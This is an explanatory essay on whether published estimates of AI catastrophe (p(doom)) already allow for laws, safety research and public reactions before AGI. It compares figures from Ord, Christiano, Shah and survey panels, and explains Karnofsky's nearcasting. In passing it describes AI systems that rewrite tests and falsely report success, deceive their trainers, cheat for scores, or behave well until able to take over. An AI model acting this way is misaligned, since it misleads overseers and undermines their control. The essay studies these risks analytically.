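# Do published estimates of AI catastrophe already account for how the world will change before AGI?

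## What the estimates are, and what it means for change to be priced in

A published estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability that a person or group assigns to AI causing a disaster for humanity as a whole. The disaster may be human extinction, AI takeover (in which AI systems gain control of the future against humanity's wishes), or some other permanent loss of what humanity could have become. People in the field call this probability "p(doom)", after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The term began as slang on internet forums and among AI researchers, and newspapers began using it in 2023, when well-known scientists started to warn publicly about AI.

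Evan Hubinger leads work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, while granting that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported. A figure like his is largely about systems that nobody has built yet, namely AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and whatever follows it. Before AGI arrives, governments may pass new laws, engineers may find better safety methods, and the public may grow more or less alarmed. A forecaster may have allowed for all of that before naming a number, or may have pictured AGI arriving in a world much like the present one. Anyone who uses the number needs to know which the forecaster did, and can't tell from the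 number alone.

### Who publishes them, and how far apart they are

The most publicized estimates come from individuals. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Few of these estimates come with a date, but Hubinger's specifies both a time frame and an outcome. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports it as a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade.

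AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers since 2016, collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, according to the quartiles reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Answers to the 2023 survey were no closer together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the answers of 1,321 researchers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

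Forecasting panels and tournaments are a third source of estimates. Their organisers ask the same people about many topics, and often include superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026 about a less extreme outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. An earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

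Chatbots answer the question much more consistently than any group of humans does. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He doubts that this is an independent judgment. The models plausibly return an average of what people have written, which makes it look as if people agree when they do not.

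These numbers are degrees of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Hinton told CNN that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark that Scribner quotes next to Hinton's own estimate. That is a fair warning against reading much into the difference between 10% and 15%, but gut feelings of 10% and 0.01% are still different beliefs that would lead to different policies. A gut feeling is also about a particular event under particular circumstances, and the person who has it can usually specify both when asked.

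### What "p(doom)" leaves open

Critics of the term complain that people seldom spell out what they mean by it, including which outcome they have in mind. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill every survivor, because people live scattered across the globe and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. Collapse therefore does not imply extinction, and extinction could happen without a separate stage of collapse. The panel figure of 10% by 2100 covers outcomes in which up to nine in ten people could still be alive, so it does not measure the same thing as Hubinger's figure.

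Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% within a decade and 20% with no time limit without contradiction.

The remaining ambiguity is what a forecaster assumes about whether anybody builds AGI, how fast progress is, and whether governments and companies act in the meantime. Forecasters can easily state the outcome and the date once they think to do so. Assumptions about what happens before AGI are harder to state and easier to overlook, and they are the ones at issue here.

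### Probability with and without a condition

A conditional probability is the chance of an event assuming something else is true. An unconditional probability is the chance of the event without that assumption, given what the forecaster knows and allowing for what they don't.

Suppose a family's house has no smoke alarm. In this invented example, ten of every ten thousand such houses would have a fatal fire over the next twenty years if none of them ever got an alarm, and four would if all of them got one now. The risk is ten in ten thousand conditional on no alarm, and four in ten thousand conditional on an alarm. A friend thinks the family is equally likely to buy an alarm this week or never, so the friend's unconditional estimate is halfway between the two, at seven in ten thousand.

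The seven already accounts for the possible purchase. Investors say that expected news is "priced in" when a share's price reflects it before it arrives. Similarly, a change is priced into a forecast when the forecaster has already averaged over whether it will happen, weighted by how likely they think it is. The forecaster doesn't have to assume that it will happen. The friend, for example, gave the alarm a weight of one half. Somebody who gives an international treaty on AI one chance in twenty has also priced in the treaty, even though it will hardly change their estimate.

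Some published estimates come with stated conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their ratings. Its 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for the years 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower bar than extinction. With pragmatic mitigations in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. Both sets of ratings are conditional, so a forecast would also require an estimate of how likely the mitigations are. If those two scenarios were the only possibilities, the forecast for each risk would lie between its two figures.

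The panel's 10% and 2% are conditional too, but on the speed of AI progress. The condition doesn't specify how people respond to the danger at a given speed, so each panel member had to judge that for themselves. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their written reasons. Their estimates were conditional on fast progress, but evidently also averaged over possible human responses.

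### What can change before AGI

Pre-AGI change is any institutional, technical or social change between the date of an estimate and the arrival of AGI. The response is the part of that change that people make to reduce the risk.

Laws and treaties are the obvious candidates. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, Common Dreams reported. Narrower measures look more likely. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did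 not count toward the forecast question because both models had already been released.

Companies can also act on their own. Anthropic had voluntarily held back a model called Mythos, and the panel members drew opposite conclusions. Some took it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon step in. Others argued that industry restraint takes the place of state action. If the second group is right, a reader cannot count company policy and regulation as separate reasons for hope, since more of one may mean less of the other.

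Public concern works mostly through these two channels. A poll of more than 1,300 likely US voters found 68% in favour of the Sanders and Casar bill and 25% against, with support from 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams. Another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found more moderate views, with Americans wanting AI development to go slower but not to stop. Concern could rise sharply after a warning shot, meaning a visible AI accident or near miss short of catastrophe. Accidents of some size seem fairly likely, as the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. It is unclear whether such an event would come before AGI, or whether governments would react to it usefully.

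Before AGI, researchers may find better ways to train AI systems toward intended goals, detect deception, or keep a system under control even if its goals are bad. AI systems short of AGI may do part of this work, such as running safety experiments or monitoring other systems. The amount of safety research completed before AGI would then depend on how capable those systems are as well as on how many people work in the field.

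Change can also make things worse. Companies or countries racing each other may cut corners, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of doing this. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five most severe sources of harm, and the latter was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Institutions may also weaken when they are most needed. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Optimists and pessimists on that panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

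### Double counting and omission

A reader who is sure that new laws and better safety methods will come before AGI might lower an expert's 10% estimate of AI catastrophe to 5%. If the expert had already averaged over those laws and methods, this double counts their effect. The family's friend would make the same mistake by estimating seven in ten thousand and then lowering that figure because the family might buy an alarm.

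The opposite error is to leave out the chance that people will respond. This happens when an expert estimates only the risk if nothing more is done, and a reader repeats that estimate as a forecast of what will happen. It is like quoting ten in ten thousand as the family's risk when they are quite likely to fit an alarm.

Both errors can also occur with changes that make catastrophe more likely. A reader who raises an estimate because companies are racing may be counting the racing twice, since the forecaster may have already included it, and a reader who adopts an estimate that assumes a calm, cooperative world leaves the racing out.

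The confusion also matters for policy. In a comment on Hanania's essay, someone, apparently a reader, points out that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. Their low estimates therefore don't show that regulation is unnecessary, since expected regulation may be part of why they are low.

A reader who thinks a forecaster gave some change too little weight can adjust the estimate without double counting. For example, a reader who knows more about Congress than a machine-learning researcher does may have good reason to adjust the researcher's figure. But the reader needs some idea of how much weight the researcher already gave the change. Two researchers can both say 10%, one because she expects a serious response and would say 30% without it, the other because he expects no response but thinks the problem is fairly tractable anyway. She may already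 have counted on a treaty that would come as a complete surprise to him.

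## Forecast, business as usual and no effort: three baselines for one risk

The researcher who says 10% and would say 30% without a response is hypothetical, but a few real forecasters have published both kinds of estimate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, did so in 2020, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in 2023. For their higher figures, Ord assumed that the world carries on roughly as it is, while Christiano assumed that nobody tries to avoid the danger.

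### What each baseline means

An all-things-considered estimate is a plain forecast. It averages over the courses that people's efforts might take, from neglect to a worldwide ban, as the friend's estimate averaged over buying and not buying a smoke alarm. If C is the catastrophe and r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible courses of effort, then

P(C) = P(r₁) × P(C | r₁) + P(r₂) × P(C | r₂) + …

where P(C | r₁) means the probability of catastrophe given that people follow course r₁.

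A business-as-usual estimate is the probability of catastrophe if present levels or trends of effort to reduce the risk continue. A no-effort estimate is the probability if nobody, or no member of a named group, tries to reduce it. Both are conditional, so neither involves judging how likely its condition is.

The business-as-usual and no-effort conditions apply only to what people do about the risk. AI keeps improving and companies keep competing in the meantime, so a business-as-usual estimate isn't an estimate of the risk if AGI arrived in today's world.

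If effort helps at all, the no-effort figure should be the highest of the three. The forecast need not be lower than the business-as-usual figure. Someone who expects governments to lose interest, or companies to drop precautions they now take, should forecast a higher risk than business as usual implies. Ord and Christiano both expect people to do more, so their forecasts are the lower number in each pair.

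### Ord's one in six and one in three

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, or through a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. Ord puts the probability of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting every cause from asteroids to AI. He dates a catastrophe from when people can no longer prevent it, so warming that passed the point of no return this century would count even if it destroyed civilisation much later.

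In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that his figure is not the risk if everyone just carries on, although people often interpret such figures that way. If humanity went on mostly ignoring these risks while its power grew, he would put the risk at about one in three. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks people will probably remove one, and that they could basically remove both if they made a serious effort.

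Ord writes in the book that he published the lower figure because assuming business as usual would have made his estimates substantially higher and overstated the chance that a catastrophe actually happens. His one in six already assumes that people will respond to the danger, so lowering it because they will respond would be double counting. But he told his interviewers that one in three might in some sense be the better headline, since it is roughly the amount of risk that people could eliminate.

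Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord why he expected such efforts. He answered that AI and engineered pandemics, which he considers the two largest risks, were each unlikely to cause a catastrophe within a year but could do so over the century. As these technologies mature, he expects signs of their power that nobody can ignore, and near misses that show what an uncontrolled version can do. He hopes that people who already worry about the risks will persuade others even before then. He thinks they can reach almost anyone if they talk about the loss of everything people value instead of arguing in the field's usual mathematical style.

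These are reasons to expect some response, but they give little basis for estimating its size, such as whether it would halve the risk or reduce it by a tenth. They also depend on the danger being visible. Ord claimed that if the risks are as large as he believes, this will become more obvious and people will react. That is less reassuring for a danger that stays hidden until it is too late to act.

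Ord warns that each estimate in his table could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a blog post about the table, calls even that range surprisingly narrow for such a topic. Ord's view that people's efforts will halve the risk, from one in three to one in six, could be about right even if both figures are far off. A factor of two is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but if Ord has misjudged how dangerous the technologies are, the error probably affects both figures in the same direction.

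### Whether Ord's AI figure includes a response

Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI alone at one in ten. In the interview he split this into a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and an 80% chance that it survives the transition in charge of its own future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives 10%. The estimate is for existential catastrophe, and Ord says he isn't claiming that AI would kill everyone. He based the 50% partly on surveys in which AI experts and the public both gave about that figure. For the 80%, he pointed out that the people working on alignment find it extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful.

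The AI figure very probably allows for a response, although he did not repeat at this point that his numbers do, and the argument for the 80% sounds like a description of how the research stood in 2020. The book's explanation applies to his estimates in general. AI also accounts for more than half of the one in six, and it was one of the two risks he used to explain why people would react.

Later in the conversation, Ord considered whether an obvious danger would stop people from finishing such a system. He found this less reassuring than one might hope, because countries had strategic reasons to build nuclear weapons despite the danger, and if developers disagree about the risk of an AI system, those who think it is small will go ahead. Ord had evidently thought about how people would respond to AI and why that response might fail.

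A response could affect either part of the calculation. A treaty that kept everyone from building such a system this century would lower the 50%, and better alignment research would raise the 80%. Ord doesn't say how much of either he assumed. He also doesn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Doubling his one in ten to match the other pair would assume that people's efforts reduce the risk from AI by the same proportion as the total risk, which he never claims.

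What the one in ten covers is also unclear. *The Precipice* concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but it also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* couldn't determine whether the estimate includes these. This affects what counts as a response. If the estimate includes misuse, for example, the effort Ord is averaging over includes stopping criminals from getting powerful AI.

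### Christiano's two pairs

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published a list of his probabilities in 2023, including a 22% chance of AI takeover. When a reader asked whether the numbers took prevention into account, he replied that they were all-things-considered estimates, which included the fact that people will do their best.

Christiano's 22% has two parts. He gives a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, which includes any takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7% is the chance that those systems don't take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover happens later.

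In the comments, he first wrote that he would perhaps give a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort whatsoever, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. In a follow-up, he restated his view as more like 50% for takeover by AI systems that humans build if there is no effort to avoid it, compared with 15% unconditionally.

Because the 50% covers only takeover by systems that humans build, it should be compared with the 15%, which covers the same event. The 22% also includes takeovers by later generations of AI, so comparing it with the 50% would make effort look less useful than Christiano thinks it is. His closest no-effort counterpart to the 22% is a probability of maybe 80% to 90% that AI would eventually take over if people continued to make no effort indefinitely, provided nothing else went wrong.

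The restatement also changed the condition from no policy effort to no effort of any kind. Christiano had explained that he was somewhat optimistic even without policy, because firms might avoid a takeover just by trying to make a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. He assumed that there wouldn't be many new laws against AI, but that the existing police and armed forces would buy AI systems from the developers and use them to enforce the law and win wars. Read literally, "no effort" also rules out the concerned staff, which should make takeover more likely, yet his estimate stayed at 50%. He may simply not have been aiming for that much precision, since he says his figures deserve half a significant figure and vary from day to day.

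Christiano's 50% mostly reflects uncertainty about how hard the problem is. He doesn't know, for example, whether AI systems will learn to deceive the people who train them, or whether a model that has learned to answer easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly. If the answers are favourable, ordinary commercial care may be enough. Someone confident that the problem is hard would start from a much higher no-effort figure, as one of the people he was arguing with did.

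### The same level or the same trend

Koehler asked Ord whether business as usual meant extending roughly what people do now, without much more effort, as opposed to doing nothing at all. Ord agreed but said the idea is hard to define, because it could mean that trends stay at their present level or that they continue on their present trajectory. This is partly why he prefers to publish a forecast, since a probability normally means a best guess about what will happen.

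The two readings can imply very different amounts of safety work. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that their number has been growing by 20% a year (both figures are invented). Over the next decade, they would do 10,000 person-years of work if their number stayed at 1,000, and about 26,000 if it kept growing at the same rate. Even frozen effort is ambiguous, because the rest of the industry may be growing. If it also grows by 20% a year, a safety field that stays at 1,000 people will have about a sixth of its present share of the industry after ten years. One forecaster might hold the number of people constant and another the share, and both could call the result business as usual.

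A trend also depends on the period measured. Safety work may have grown much faster in the year after a public scare than over the previous ten, and a forecaster has to decide which rate to extend. The trend may also already include a response to the risk. If laws have been getting stricter every few years, business as usual includes further laws, and a forecaster who expects exactly that will give the same number for business as usual as for the forecast.

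Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, states his version of frozen effort unusually clearly in *Success without dignity*. He considers a "minimal-dignity" future in which the communities and research fields that work specifically on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence from now on and produce no very surprising insights. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even then. The condition applies only to these specialists, so AI companies may still hire more engineers to make their products reliable, and governments may still regulate AI for other reasons. This future could therefore contain a good deal more safety work than the present does.

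### A product fault that is also a safety fault

"No effort" means zero whether one extends a level or a trend, but it is hard to decide what counts as effort. Suppose a company sells an AI system that writes software. Users discover that when the system can't get a program to pass its tests, it sometimes changes the tests and reports success. The company retrains the system until it stops. This is an ordinary product repair, because customers wanted working software. But safety researchers also worry about more capable AI misleading the people who check its work, so the repair may make takeover slightly less likely.

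Whether the repair happens depends on the baseline, and under "no effort" it also depends on whether one counts effort by its motive or by its effect:

| Baseline | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|
| Frozen effort | A team of today's size repairs it, but has less time for each fault as the company sells more products |
| Effort on its present trend | The team keeps growing at its recent rate, and finds and repairs more faults of this kind |
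| No effort, by motive | The company repairs it because customers complain, and nobody asks whether it is a sign of something worse |
| No effort, by effect | The company leaves it alone, because any repair that lowers the risk of takeover counts as effort |

Counting precautions by their effect produces a strange world. A company that never repaired such faults would lose its customers. If the whole industry did this, investors would put in less money, and AGI might arrive much later or not at all. Removing the precautions would then also remove part of the danger, which the forecaster did not intend. Nobody knows the effect of a repair in advance, either. Retraining might only teach the system to hide the changed tests better, which would increase the risk.

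If only actions motivated by concern about AI takeover count as effort, the no-effort world remains recognisable. The company would have repaired the fault even if nobody had ever thought of AI takeover, so a no-effort estimate already accounts for the repair.

Two essays on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, consider what happens when companies behave more or less like this. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* makes a "naive safety effort" assumption, under which AI companies put substantial work into making their models behave safely in day-to-day situations but aren't especially vigilant about a full takeover. In the other essay, companies test their systems, need some degree of safety in order to sell them, and react when early problems appear. Misaligned AI still ends up in control of the world, because safety is hard to measure and competition pushes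 everyone to move fast. Christiano thinks that commercial care of this kind might well be enough. His disagreement with the essays is about the risk itself, since he and both essays assume that companies will make ordinary product repairs.

But motives are often mixed. The engineer who proposes the repair may be worried about takeover, while the manager who approves it is worried about sales. Companies may also adopt a training technique because it improves their products, even though somebody invented it out of concern about takeover. It isn't clear whether a world without effort would have that technique. The narrower phrase "no policy effort" has a similar problem because, as Christiano noted, voluntary measures are hard to separate from government regulation. A company may add a safeguard voluntarily because it expects a law to require one soon.

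### Is "no effort" a coherent supposition?

Christiano raised this objection to his own numbers. He called the ambiguity pretty serious and said that "no effort" doesn't seem to be a fully coherent counterfactual (an imagined alternative to what actually happens). One possible reason is that hardly anyone who runs an AI company wants to lose control of the future to a machine. To make no effort at all, they would have to be unaware of the danger or not care about it, and people that different would probably build and sell AI differently too.

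The no-effort assumption also becomes harder to maintain the longer it has to hold. It is easy to imagine everyone neglecting the problem for a year or two, but to neglect it indefinitely they would have to ignore more and more evidence as AI systems grew more powerful. Christiano's no-effort figure is about 50% for the AI that humans build and 80% to 90% for eventual takeover, so the estimate depends heavily on how long the neglect is assumed to last.

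A forecaster can make the no-effort supposition more precise by specifying whose effort stops, from when, for how long, and whether an action counts as effort because of its motive or its effect. For example, the condition could be "From today until AGI, nobody does anything that they would not have done if they had never heard of AI takeover." This is odd, but clear enough for two people to argue about the same thing. Nobody expects to see such a world, though, so experience will never show directly whether the estimate was good.

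In the discussion of Christiano's figures, another participant avoided having to imagine a world of indifferent people by estimating the risk if whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. But this condition comes close to assuming the catastrophe, because measures are insufficient when they fail to prevent it. The resulting probability will be high almost regardless of how much people do, so it can't serve as a no-effort estimate.

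A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* proposed that forecasters estimate the risk separately for the current trajectory, a future in which society acts more wisely and one in which it makes major mistakes, and give the probability of each. These estimates would supply the terms of the formula for P(C), and forecasters would not have to choose one scenario as business as usual. But this would take more work, and they would still have to define each scenario.

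Ord acknowledged that forecasting a risk is awkward when the answer depends on whether people follow the advice that comes with the forecast. He wrote *The Precipice* to make people take these risks seriously, and his estimate of one in six is lower because he assumed that many of them would. If readers concluded from the lower figure that others were already dealing with the problem, they might do less than Ord assumed, and the figure would be too low.

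These problems of definition matter less than they might seem when a reader is deciding whether to lower a forecast, because Ord and Christiano both made clear that their lower figures already allow for people's efforts. That is true however the higher figures are defined.

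## Estimates that suppose a world like today's, or no help from one group

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, guessed in 2019 that AI had about a 90% chance of not causing human extinction by working against people, even if one particular group did nothing more to prevent it. Ord and Christiano published forecasts as well as conditional figures, but Shah gave only a conditional figure. Getting a forecast from it requires working out what his condition excludes and what it still includes.

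### A world without longtermists

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asked Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said 80% to 90%, then settled on 90%, although he thought that was far too confident for a question about the future.

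Later in the conversation he described the world he had in mind, in which the field of AI safety vanishes but its existing work remains. So do conscientious AI researchers who were not influenced by effective altruism or the rationalist community, two overlapping movements with a strong interest in AI risk. He thought these researchers would still notice and correct failures. In its summary, AI Impacts called the missing people "current longtermists", meaning roughly those who work on AI safety because they think protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

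Shah's 90% therefore already includes much of what might change before AGI. He expected AI to progress gradually, so that systems would fail in minor ways before any could fail catastrophically. He expected ordinary researchers to fix the underlying faults instead of patching over them, and pointed to the large amount of fairness research that began once people noticed AI systems were unfair. He also thought that companies would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else, and that AI systems would become easier to understand as they learned the concepts people use. In a newsletter about five months later, Shah wrote that most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that the machine-learning community wouldn't ignore, and from finding the arguments for danger incomplete.

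A reader who lowers the remaining 10% because companies will react to warning shots is therefore counting that reaction twice. Lowering it because of what safety specialists have done since 2019 is legitimate, because the condition excludes their work. It is less clear whether new laws justify lowering it. The condition permits them, but none of the reasons Shah gave in the interview depends on new laws, so he may have given them little weight or not considered them.

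Shah didn't estimate how much the missing group would help. Christiano came closer to doing so in another interview from the same series. As Shah summarised it, Christiano thought that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. Christiano may have expected such effort to achieve less than it could. Both figures also measure lost value, which doesn't translate directly into a probability of extinction.

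The 90% also depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, Shah would put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more. If his overall 10% averages over both gradual and sudden progress, he can't have given the sudden jump more than about a one-in-seven chance, because a seventh of 70% is already 10%.

### One figure in three reports

Three descriptions of the 90% soon appeared, and none of them quite matches Bergal's question:

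| Wording | Whose help is missing | What AI is 90% likely to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | "Us", doing safety research or something like it | Things not going well |
| Summary by AI Impacts | Current longtermists | Human extinction through AI working against people |
| Forum post introducing the interview | Unspecified | Being unsafe |
| Newsletter by Shah | Longtermists | Existential catastrophe |

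A reader who was collecting risk estimates objected to this in the forum post's comments. If the chance of avoiding extinction and the chance of avoiding every bad outcome are both 90%, then there is practically no chance of a bad outcome short of extinction. The reader found that conclusion much too strong.

Shah replied that the AI Impacts summary had the best wording. He had been talking only about AI systems that pursue their own goals against people, and had asked AI Impacts to add a note to the transcript saying so. The reader then asked why he had answered so narrowly when Bergal's question was general. Shah said it was just what came to mind, but offered an explanation after the fact. He thinks technical research matters mainly for this narrow kind of risk, so a question about a world without safety research made him think of it. The condition in the question therefore probably affected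 which catastrophe he estimated. He mostly declined to estimate the chance of other disasters, such as AI corrupting people's values or preventing them from changing. He said the answer could be above 90% or close to zero, depending on what one means by people's "actual" values.

The AI Impacts summary contains a second condition, which is that the 90% is Shah's view before taking other researchers' opinions into account. He considered himself an optimist among alignment researchers, so giving his colleagues' views some weight would presumably raise his estimate of the risk. Adding the longtermists' work back in would lower it, so his all-things-considered estimate could have been on either side of 10%.

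Shah warned against taking the number too seriously. He said that at another time of day he might have given 80% or 95%, which would double or halve the risk, but probably not 70% or 99%. He also thought he agreed more with the philosopher Will MacAskill, whose number was very different, than with a random safety researcher who said 90%.

### Shah's view in December 2025

Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, so the 2019 condition would remove his own team's work. In an interview recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He meant powerful AI systems pursuing ambitious goals that conflict with people's. He thought the arguments did make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. His host, Wiblin, summarised the view as "plausible but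 unlikely".

One of Shah's reasons is that companies train AI on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. They may accidentally reward a system for deceiving them, but the natural result is a system that cheats to get a good score by the end of the task. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. Short-term cheating might develop into such goals, but Shah doesn't expect it to.

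This later view is closer to a forecast than the 90% was, since it relies on the alignment techniques that AI companies already use, including those from safety teams like his. In 2019 "by default" meant a world without further help from safety specialists, but in 2025 it seems to mean roughly the current course of AI development, including those specialists' work.

Shah still expects people to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He concedes that at some point AI systems will become powerful enough to take over, and that a system aware of this might behave well until then. Safety techniques developed on weaker systems would have to keep working once systems are that powerful. He also takes little comfort from how well today's models behave, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that worried him.

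He had assumed that ordinary researchers would respond to failures, and some of what he reports from Google DeepMind bears on that. The company used to survey its researchers on AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named some improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4. Researchers evidently do respond, but to AI becoming more capable, which isn't quite what he predicted. Acting on their concern is also slow, because a new model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once and a change that makes it safer can interfere with any of the others. The company can make only a few such changes at a time.

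He worries more about whether governance will keep up than about whether safety research will. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, he expects it to speed up safety research as well, because the two are similar. Governing is a different skill, and governments may not be willing to use AI for it.

Shah said that disagreement about whether AI will take over is by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to resolve it. If he is right, a pause is most likely in worlds where one is needed, provided evidence of the danger appears in time. He doesn't expect such evidence, because he thinks there probably won't be a problem. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and a commenter on *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a repost of the interview, took this to mean that he would support a pause if he saw imminent danger.

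### Nearcasting

Shah's condition removes only one group from the future. In 2022, Karnofsky proposed something more drastic called nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He took the name from nowcasting, in which analysts estimate who would win an election held today, an easier task than predicting the real result months later.

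Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%. He finds this unsurprising because nobody knows how much safety research there will be by the time such AI arrives, or how seriously people will take the danger. A nearcast sets those questions aside so that people can discuss the others.

He gave three reasons for working this way. First, a nearcast is a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ and whether that changes what people should do. Second, it focuses on the case where transformative AI comes soon, when the world will have had the least time to change and thinking ahead will be most useful. Third, people can repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their answers change. He admitted that this is weak feedback, but said it is better than most of the feedback available on the subject.

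His own nearcast is about an imaginary company called Magma, a name borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year, mainly by training a model on human approval and disapproval across many tasks. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying something similar but less safe. Researchers still understand little of what goes on inside their models. AI has many new commercial uses but can't yet automate science, and the world economy isn't growing explosively.

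Any probability estimated from this scenario is conditional on it, and Karnofsky expected every nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. He said the most important difference from reality is that the scenario implies an extremely fast transition, probably faster than he expects, because it puts transformative AI a year away in a world that still looks like today's.

A forecast could put the risk higher or lower than the nearcast does, so a reader can't turn the nearcast into a forecast simply by lowering the risk a little. Holding the world still leaves out new laws, better safety methods and public alarm, so the scenario may be more dangerous than the real future. But the scenario also assumes that Magma is fairly cautious and has time to spare, and neither may be true of a real company.

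### Two estimates for Magma

Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and Charlotte Siegmann extended Karnofsky's scenario and estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Lifland put it at 25% (range 10% to 50%) and Siegmann at 56% (range 42% to 78%). Each was 90% sure that their estimate would still fall within their range after a few months of full-time thought. Like Shah's 90%, both estimates were independent impressions, formed before adjusting for other people's beliefs.

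Siegmann built her figure from two probabilities. The first, a, is the chance that the AI does what its developers intend without months of extra work, which she put at 10% to 60%. The second, b, is the chance that Magma deals with the problem if there is one:

P(catastrophe avoided) = a + (1 − a) × b

She gave Magma a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants. It would succeed 50% to 90% of the time with them and 10% of the time without them, which puts b between 30% and 50%. The midpoints, 35% for a and 40% for b, give 61%, not far from the 56% her model produced from the full ranges.

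Siegmann added that her estimate would change if she knew how many people were working on alignment in the scenario, which could be only Magma's staff or many more. Lifland wrote that he might be significantly more pessimistic about a company with less time or less caution than Magma, and more optimistic if transformative AI took longer to arrive. Both named facts about the years before AGI that the scenario either fixes or leaves out.

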